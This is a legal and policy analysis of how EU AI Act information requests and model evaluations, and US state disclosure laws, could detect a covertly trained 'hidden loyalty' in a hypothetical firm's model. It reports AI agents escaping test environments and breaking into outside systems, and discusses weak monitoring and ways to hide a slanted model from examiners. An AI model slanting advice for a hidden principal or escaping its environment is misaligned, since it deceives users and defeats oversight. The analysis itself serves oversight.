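| Computing power and training time | Annex XI | May not add up if the company has left out a training run |
| Evaluation methods and results, adversarial tests, alignment work and fine-tuning | Annex XI and Article 55 | May contain odd results that nobody followed up |
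| Serious incidents and the company's response | Article 55 | May show earlier signs of the behavior |
| Protection of the model and its infrastructure | Article 55 | May show who can copy or alter the weights |
| How the company has used the model, which versions exist, and plans for the next six months | Code of Practice | May point to earlier versions for comparison, and to models that helped build or test other models |

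Annex XI does not require providers to list the people who may change the model. Article 55 comes closest, since a provider can hardly demonstrate good security without showing who has access to the weights. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories are also expected to guard against insider threats, so they should have some documentation of this.

If nobody at a company knows of a behavior, these records will mostly help an examiner decide where to look. They can do more against a deliberate loyalty. Bellwater's documentation should cover the late training run, including its data and purpose. The four people behind the loyalty would have to omit the run or describe it falsely, and either could expose the company to a fine. But the company writes the documentation itself, in as much detail as it thinks the model's size and risk require. A plausible, fairly general account of "fine-tuning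 for policy advice" might satisfy a reader with no reason to doubt it.

### How far "any additional information" stretches

The best evidence at Bellwater, such as the log of the late run, the restricted dataset and the tester's report, is not in the standard documentation. The Commission can request these items as additional information if it needs them to assess compliance with the Act, so it has to connect them to one of the provider's duties.

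The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks gives the Commission its most promising grounds for asking about a model's hidden loyalty. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the risks providers must address include harmful manipulation and threats to basic rights. A model that slants its advice to governments fits these risks fairly well, but one that gently recommends its maker's products to shoppers might not, which would weaken the Commission's case for asking about it.

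No court has ruled on the limits of Article 91 of the AI Act, but older cases from EU competition law deal with similar wording. In *SEP v Commission* (1994), the Court of Justice accepted that information is necessary if the Commission could reasonably suppose, when asking, that it would help establish whether an infringement took place. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the court annulled a long questionnaire because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. If judges apply the same approach to Article 91, they would probably uphold a demand for the logs of every run that altered a released model, but annul a demand for all staff messages about the model if the Commission stated no concern.

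Officials also have to know what to ask for. They could ask many providers for a list of all training runs on a released model, with the date and datasets of each run and the employee who started it. Such a request would look routine and would not reveal whether officials suspected anyone. At Bellwater, the leadership would have to either disclose the late run or leave it out, and officials would need a way to check that the list was complete.

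Underlying records can change an outsider's judgment even when the company is not hiding a loyalty. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior in its models. METR's best guess was that this was right, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

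The unpublished material did not change METR's overall conclusion, but it weakened one of the reasons for it. Someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring more than METR did. Anthropic shared the examples voluntarily, and a less willing company could have withheld them. The Commission seems well within its powers to request the full version of a risk report under Article 91, including the incidents behind it, because the report bears directly on how the provider assesses systemic risk.

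### Whether a company must reply, and the cost of refusing

The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", a term with a technical meaning in EU competition law. A company can ignore a simple request without penalty, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. To force a reply, the Commission has to adopt a formal decision. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, makes the same distinction.

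The AI Act has only one kind of request for information. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. On that wording, a reply is compulsory however the Commission labels the request.

There are some signs of a gentler approach to unanswered requests. Article 91 obliges the Commission to warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, but not for silence, which resembles the competition rules on simple requests. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and companies risk a fine if they ignore that too. Ignoring the first request would therefore probably only delay the risk of a fine, while a false answer carries that risk from the start.

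The maximum fine for refusing a request for information is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The same ceiling applies to false answers and breaches of the Act. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of worldwide annual turnover or €7.5 million, but an annotated copy of the law, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, shows that those figures belong to Article 99(5), a separate rule on misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million under Article 101, compared with €100 million under Christoph's figures.

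The Commission can impose the fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. These time limits matter for covert behavior, which may come to light long after training.

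The maximum fine is the same for a refusal as for the underlying breach, so a company cannot reduce the maximum fine it faces by withholding information. But if Bellwater's leaders expected to lose their government customers and their jobs after disclosure, they might still prefer a fine of 3% of the company's turnover, especially since the company would pay it and they would not.

### Self-incrimination and legal privilege

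Neither Article 91 nor the July 2026 procedural regulation has a rule on self-incrimination or confidential communication with lawyers. Competition cases are again the best guide, because the Court of Justice derived its rules there from general rights of defense that should also apply when the Commission can fine an AI company.

In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the court held that a company must answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if they help to prove an infringement. The company need not give answers that would amount to admitting one. The court struck out questions in which the Commission asked Orkem, a French chemical company, about the purpose of certain measures as well as the facts.

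Bellwater would then have to state which datasets it used in the late run and who started the run, and to produce the log. It could probably refuse to say whether it had trained the model to mislead officials. That limit matters because the purpose of the training distinguishes a hidden loyalty from an accident. The AI Act may partly compensate for this limit, because Annex XI requires providers to record "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". That record should exist before any investigation, and the Commission can demand it as a document. It is unclear whether a court would see a conflict with *Orkem*.

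Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies when their answers could expose them to punishment, as the court confirmed in *DB v Consob* (2021). Article 91 is addressed to companies, so the stronger right rarely applies.

Legal privilege is narrower in EU competition law than many American companies would expect. In *AM&S Europe v Commission* (1982), the Court of Justice held that privilege covers a company's communications with an independent lawyer only if they concern its defense and the lawyer is entitled to practice in an EU member state. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), it confirmed that advice from in-house lawyers is not covered. If Bellwater's general counsel had written a memo about the tester's complaint, the Commission could probably obtain it. On a strict reading of *AM&S*, it could also obtain advice from a San Francisco law firm whose lawyers are not entitled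 to practice in the EU.

### The Hugging Face incident and the first requests

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Days later, on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's later assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, found that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

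At a briefing that Foo reported on 31 July, officials said both companies had told the Commission before the public found out. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the Act required one.

The Commission made its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that there were two sets of questions with different recipients.

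The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen did not name the developers. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission sent the copyright questions to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

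Virkkunen explained that some providers received no safety questions because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. That is a reasonable way to use a small staff, but it favors companies that seem cooperative. According to Christoph, the Commission also promises in its guidelines to place more trust in companies that sign the Code of Practice and to send more requests to those that don't. Bellwater's safety team and lawyers are honest and helpful, and the company would probably have signed the Code, so it might well be among the last to receive a demanding request.

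The Commission sent formal questions about the summer's incidents in the fall. On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told the scientific panel the same day that the first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

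By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This last question is the most relevant to covert behavior, because a company that cannot monitor a model well may not know how the model tends to behave.

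As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not announced any findings or fines. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open before the end of the month.

These cases show that the Commission will press companies for more information when their voluntary answers seem inadequate. They are a weaker test of whether it could discover something a company conceals, because the break-ins had outside victims and the companies reported them first. According to Euronews, the scientific panel's experts worry that many other incidents go unreported.

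### Models that a company has not released

It is unclear whether the AI Act applied when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out during testing, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. Scannell argued that the law's drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests, and that it was a stretch to treat an escape as putting the agent into service.

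An unnamed Commission official took a middle position, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. Scannell's reading seems closer to the wording of Article 2(8), while the Commission's better fits the Act's aim of controlling systemic risks. The courts may have to decide, perhaps in a case arising from these requests.

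Even the Commission's position would be little help with a hidden loyalty in an unreleased model, because that position depends on a visible effect outside the laboratory. A model that quietly favored one executive in a company's internal work might never break into anything or affect anyone in the EU in a way officials could see.

The Act may not cover internal deployment, where a company uses a model for its own work. On the narrower reading, the Act covers general-purpose models only once a company places them on the EU market. The privacy and AI governance association IAPP takes this view in its *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, citing Article 2(8) and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research or prototyping before market release.

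Pistillo argues that many internally deployed models fall within the Act anyway. To make a model useful to its staff, a company normally builds it into a larger system with tools, data and permissions. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this view, the exemption for testing ends when staff start using the model for real work.

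A separate exemption in Article 2(6) covers systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly because another recital distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. He borrows a test from EU chemicals law based on the scale and purpose of the work. On his reading, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it would be exempt, but a model that helps engineers improve the company's training process would not.

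He acknowledges that the test is imperfect. Some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous, and basic AI research often ends up in products. Recital 97 also poses a difficulty, since it excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) limits that exclusion to models without systemic risk, so it would not cover the most capable internal models.

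Geography may be a bigger obstacle. Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" remains unclear. If a company's European staff use an internal system, the argument for coverage is fairly strong. If only engineers in California use it, the Commission would have to argue that someone in the EU uses the system's output, which Article 2(1)(c) covers for AI systems. That could be hard to establish without the information the Commission is requesting.

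The Commission can still request information about Bellwater's current model because the company sells it in the EU. The required documentation covers how Bellwater trained the model, including training runs before release. But Bellwater might also have a newer model that only its San Francisco engineers use and that writes training examples for the next public release. A loyalty in the internal model might pass to the public one through those examples. The Commission's right to ask about the internal model today would depend on the disputed reading of the Act. Once the next public model went on sale in the EU, Bellwater would have to document where that model's training data came from, and the Commission could ask about the internal model.

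## EU access to the model itself

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power under Article 92 of the AI Act to examine a model directly. This power matters because a provider's documents may contain no sign of a covert behavior.

### Grounds for an evaluation

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose model. The first is to check whether the provider complies with the Act when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This ground applies to any general-purpose model, but officials normally have to request information first. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It applies only to models with systemic risk and requires no earlier request.

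If Bellwater described its late training run only as "fine-tuning for policy advice" and gave no more detail when asked, the Commission could reasonably call the information insufficient. If Bellwater gave a false answer that looked complete, officials would see no gap, and they would have to rely on the second ground and treat slanted advice to governments as a systemic risk.

The second ground does not require officials to suspect a particular company. In principle, the AI Office could evaluate every model with systemic risk, and so examine Bellwater's model without revealing any suspicion. It would still have to give reasons for each request, and a court might not accept a general program of checks as a specific enough reason.

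Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Board can't veto it, but people in 27 governments may hear of the evaluation in advance. As with a request for information, the AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, in this case about its internal testing and safeguards.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

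The scientific panel can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and can include information the panel gathered itself. After informing the Board, the Commission may use any of its powers over general-purpose models to assess the matter.

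An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, according to *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, Springlex's online copy of the rule. The panel has 60 members, so at least 31 have to agree. That seems workable for a danger that is already public. But an expert who noticed that a model's advice to officials favored one side would have to persuade 30 colleagues that this was a concrete risk to the EU, perhaps with only a few dozen conversations as evidence. The AI Office can start an evaluation without an alert, so the expert might achieve more with an informal call.

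### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through APIs (interfaces that let other software send requests to a model) and other appropriate technical means, including source code. The details are in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 and which came into force on 10 August.

To obtain access, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. Without these requirements, a reluctant provider could offer a connection so slow that evaluators would finish only a fraction of their tests.

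The regulation sets no standard number of days for giving access, but the provider must give it "without undue delay" and within the deadline set in each case. The provider can ask for an extension on the same terms as for a request for information. It can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but this suspends the decision only if the court orders it.

Under Article 2 of the regulation, access may include:

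- the model through an API or through the provider's internal tools
- the source code
- the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running.

The list of access types is open-ended, and the Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. Company researchers often work with versions and settings that customers never see, including models without the usual safeguards. Access to the system's state probably covers the model's internal activity, which evaluators could study using probes and learned features. Access to the weights would also let them train the model.

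The provider must make sure no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Such constraints include usage limits and filters that block some prompts before they reach the model.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' work, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. If Bellwater's senior engineers could read the evaluators' prompts, they would soon notice that many came from someone posing as an official with a question about Bellwater. They could then alter the model or prepare an explanation. But the company's staff would have to switch the logs off, and evaluators would need a way to confirm they had. Logs also help a company detect theft of its weights, so even an honest provider might object to unrecorded access.

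As with a request for information, the provider gets advance warning, so Bellwater might have time to retrain the model before evaluators see it. The AI Office could partly protect itself by first putting a large set of questions to the released model through an ordinary customer account, then comparing the answers with those it receives during the evaluation.

### Who carries out the evaluation

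The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can select them through an open call, a standing list or a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations for the Commission. Experts declare their interests and must keep what they learn confidential and secure. The provider can object to an appointment, and the Commission may end the appointment if the provider clearly proves in its objection that the expert does not meet the criteria.

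These rules could be awkward in such a small field. The organizations that know most about testing frontier models gained much of that experience by working with developers. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, relied partly on unpublished material from the company. The Commission only has to take such ties into account, so it could still appoint an expert with them, but Bellwater might cite those ties to challenge the results. University researchers would often have fewer ties but less experience with models of this size.

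The AI Office is also developing a system to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organizations in July 2026 and published its views that October in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The scores are meant for evaluators who help providers meet the providers' duties under Article 55, but the Commission could also use them to choose experts for an Article 92 evaluation.

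### What examiners would still need

The regulation covers nearly everything examiners need to experiment on a finished model, but their access to the materials and people behind the model is less certain.

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation mentions training data. The regulation does require providers to give access to "all the elements" of the model that an evaluation needs, and the Commission could argue that these include the data. It seems more natural, though, to regard the data as something used to make the model than as part of it. Article 91 is a safer basis for a request, because the data could count as additional information. A request for the restricted dataset from Bellwater's late run would probably survive a challenge, but a request for everything the model trained on would be harder to justify, and the AI Office might struggle to store and search that much data.

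It is less clear whether the Commission can access earlier versions of a model. Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and Bellwater could argue that the copy from before the late run is a different model, which it never sold. The Commission could reply that Bellwater's engineers can open that copy, and that the regulation allows access at the level of employees. That reply is reasonable, but no court has tested it. Under Article 91, the Commission can certainly ask which versions exist, but a file of model weights may not count as information that a provider must supply. The regulation's rules on submitting evidence give the Commission some support, because they treat source code as a kind of information.

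Article 92, like Article 91, obliges only the provider, so the Commission can't compel interviews with staff. Officials can ask questions in a structured dialogue, but the provider decides who attends. At Bellwater, an evaluator would probably never meet the data engineer who saw the restricted dataset or the tester who reported the one-sided advice.

| What examiners need | Article 92 (access to the model) | Article 91 (information) |
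|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted questioning | Yes | No |
| Weights and internal activity | Yes | Doubtful |
| Further training of the model | Probably, using the weights or employee-level access | No |
| Training code | Probably, as source code | Probably, if necessary to assess compliance |
| Earlier versions of the model | Unclear | A list of versions, yes; the weights themselves, unclear |
| Training data | Doubtful | A description, yes; the data itself, probably, if the request is specific |
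| Run logs, problem reports and staff messages | Doubtful | Yes, if necessary to assess compliance |
| Interviews with staff | No | No |

In a case like Bellwater's, the Commission would therefore need both powers. It could use Article 91 to obtain the list of training runs, the log of the late run and the restricted dataset, and Article 92 to obtain the current model and, if its argument succeeded, the earlier copy. Evaluators could compare the two versions and look for the effects of that dataset. With only the current model, they could still question it and try limited retraining, but they would find it harder to show when the bias arose.

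The AI Office is exploring a fuller kind of access through embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the office invited experts to an online workshop on these evaluations in January 2027. One question for the workshop is whether evaluators should also see training data, internal deployment logs and incident records, and receive advance notice of new training methods.

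Embedded evaluators could get much of the access that Article 92 leaves uncertain, including conversations with staff. But the AI Office has not proposed to impose such evaluations on unwilling companies, and it would probably need a change in the law to compel employees to talk. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026).

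Martino Lena argues that access is necessary but not enough, because a model's safety also depends on choices that technical findings don't show. Companies decide what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling companies how to make them. Bellwater made one such choice when it dismissed the tester's report as noise. Evaluators with complete access to the weights would not learn of that dismissal, but it might have been harder to hide if the company had been required to explain why it closed unusual reports.

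### What can follow an evaluation

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists the measures the Commission can request. It can ask a provider to comply with its duties on documentation and on appointing a representative in the EU, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. Strong evidence from documents or a witness would not be enough without an evaluation. Article 93 doesn't set this condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, though the Commission must still show that the measure is necessary and appropriate.

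A provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case without a formal finding that they broke the law. A settlement could fix a dangerous model quickly, but in a case of hidden loyalty it might end the investigation too early. Bellwater's leadership could offer to retrain the model and add new checks before anyone had established who ordered the original training. The regulation gives some protection, because the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if it relied on incomplete or misleading information.

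In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A subtle bias in policy advice could be serious but not seem urgent enough for such an order. A provider might also challenge the rule allowing interim measures, since Article 93 deals with market restrictions and doesn't mention them. It is unclear whether the Commission could use an interim order to make Bellwater preserve the earlier copy of its model.

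The Commission can carry out an evaluation before opening proceedings. A provider has no right to see the Commission's file until it receives preliminary findings, so Bellwater could not use the file before then to learn what evidence officials had. The five-year limit on imposing fines works as it does for requests for information. A request for access or an invitation to a structured dialogue also restarts the period. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

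### The negotiations over Mythos

In its main attempt to gain access to a restricted frontier model, the EU relied on negotiation. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws, and gave it only to selected organizations through its Project Glasswing program. EU officials wanted access to prepare for attacks on European systems.

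During the talks, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier promised that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, as quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In late May, Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access in person, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Days later, Anthropic told the Commission that it would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

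ENISA could not use the model in June, although some later reports say it was shared then. The US government had barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and a related model, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The US government lifted the restrictions at the end of June, after about three weeks (Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026)). On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to effective access and promised to "intensify" the talks (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

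On 10 September, five months after Anthropic's first announcement, Regnier announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). By contrast, ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Techzine reports that ENISA may use Mythos only for defensive purposes and did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1.

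Access came less than six weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so the prospect of compulsion may have helped. But Anthropic had agreed in principle before then, and the American restrictions caused part of the delay, so the effect is hard to judge. The Commission might also have struggled to compel access, since Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organizations and the Act may not cover a model that isn't on the EU market.

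Another American order could also limit EU access. If the US government again barred foreigners from accessing a model while the Commission was demanding its weights, the developer might have to choose between an EU fine and breaking US law. Even a developer willing to cooperate might then be unable to give access.

ENISA's testing is also very different from an Article 92 evaluation aimed at covert behavior. ENISA tests what the model can do to computer systems, under terms that Anthropic agreed to. Nothing in the public reports suggests that ENISA looked for hidden loyalties or had access to the weights.

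### Whether the AI Office will use the power

No formal decision under Article 92 was publicly known by early December 2026, though one could exist because the article doesn't require the Commission to announce its evaluations. All the known enforcement steps were requests for information. If the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic prove insufficient, the Commission would have its first clear ground for an evaluation.

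Christoph counts the AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Commission enforces them itself, so it doesn't have to wait for 27 national authorities, some of which have been slow to apply the EU's data protection law. The powers also apply to companies outside Europe that sell their models there. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, notes in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", even if the company has broken no other rule.

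Christoph also points to the Digital Services Act as a precedent. The law's main duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023. Within months, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but companies began to take the law more seriously. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because the officials behind those cases had a larger staff and years of experience with competition law, and much of what they investigated was visible on the platforms.

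The AI Office has fewer people to draw on. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, without giving a headcount, and considers outside evaluators even scarcer. He cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office's workload has also grown, because it has taken on the supervision of many AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model.

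Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, became the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, whose role includes model testing and evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced his appointment in August and reported that the 60-member scientific panel had recently met for the first time. The Commission and its Joint Research Centre are also building a secure testing platform, which Techzine reports should be ready by the end of 2026. The platform could matter a great deal because a provider has a fair reason to resist handing over weights that the recipient can't protect.

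An adviser and a panel can help choose the tests, but an evaluation also needs engineers who can run a frontier model and spend weeks examining it. Bertuzzi notes in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that the Commission competes with private companies for these engineers and plans to rely on the panel and on specialized AI safety firms.

Political pressure may also hold the Commission back. In July 2026 it fined Google $1 billion under its digital markets rules, and Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs in response, according to The Next Web. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. Demanding the weights of an American company's best model would probably provoke a stronger reaction than sending it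 a questionnaire.

The Commission has so far preferred to work with companies. Mätzler describes its approach before August as very cooperative. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). The October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic showed that such cooperation can coexist with firm enforcement.

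The first evaluation will probably concern a risk that has already caused public alarm, such as AI agents breaking into outside systems. In Bertuzzi's article, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned the Commission against spending its enforcement resources only on cyberattacks and loss of control. She was worried about fundamental rights and risks to society, but a hidden loyalty could be neglected in the same way. Bellwater's model has not attacked anyone, so an AI Office with few evaluators would have little reason to start with it unless someone told the office about the late training run.

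## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws that rely on disclosure. Developers must publish their safety plans, summarize their own risk assessments and report serious incidents to a state agency, and they can face civil penalties for lying. None of the laws gives officials the AI Office's power to examine models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's has been tested.

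### The case for disclosure

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks. Disclosure laws produce evidence for later rules and let companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices. Three contributors to the report now work for organizations with a stake in the law: one writer at the state office that receives developers' reports, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI.

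The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers may therefore be able to use much the same documents in each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws a de facto national standard, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a patchwork.

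Disclosure also puts a company's account in writing on a known date. If a witness or document later contradicts that account, investigators can show what the company claimed at the time.

One objection to these laws is that developers write the reports themselves, so the reports can't expose behavior that a developer doesn't know about or wants to hide. The laws also set no safety standard that a model must meet. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

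### What developers must publish and report

The three laws define their main terms in nearly the same words. All of them apply to frontier developers, and computing used for any later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. Most duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each model, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the laws set no civil penalty for failing to do so. We assume that Bellwater is large enough for all the duties to apply.

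The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal governance, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased weights against unauthorized changes by insiders or outsiders. Developers must review it at least once a year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

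The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. SB 53 does not require the report to describe the training data or list the training runs, which the EU's documentation rules partly cover. Bellwater could therefore publish a complete report without mentioning the late run.

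Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose release could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 itself gives officials no power to demand that information, but an attorney general might obtain it with a subpoena.

Some of the most useful information may come from confidential reports. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

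This duty covers models that a company uses only internally. The status of such models under the EU's AI Act is disputed. If Bellwater's engineers used an unreleased model to write training examples, the company would have to include any assessment of that model's catastrophic risks in its summaries.

But the company decides how to conduct the assessment. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments, without setting minimum requirements for them, encourages companies to skip the assessments or do them less rigorously. SB 53 reduces this problem a little, because the developer's framework must explain how it assesses risks from internal use, and the developer must follow that framework. Arnold and Llerena also criticize limits on sharing what states learn about internal use. California's law expressly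 allows officials to pass incident reports and employee reports to the federal government, but does not mention the internal-use summaries. New York's law allows officials to share incident reports and summaries with other government bodies.

Finally, developers must report critical safety incidents. California gives them 15 days from discovery to do so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The ordinary report need only include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the office does not have to review them.

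| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
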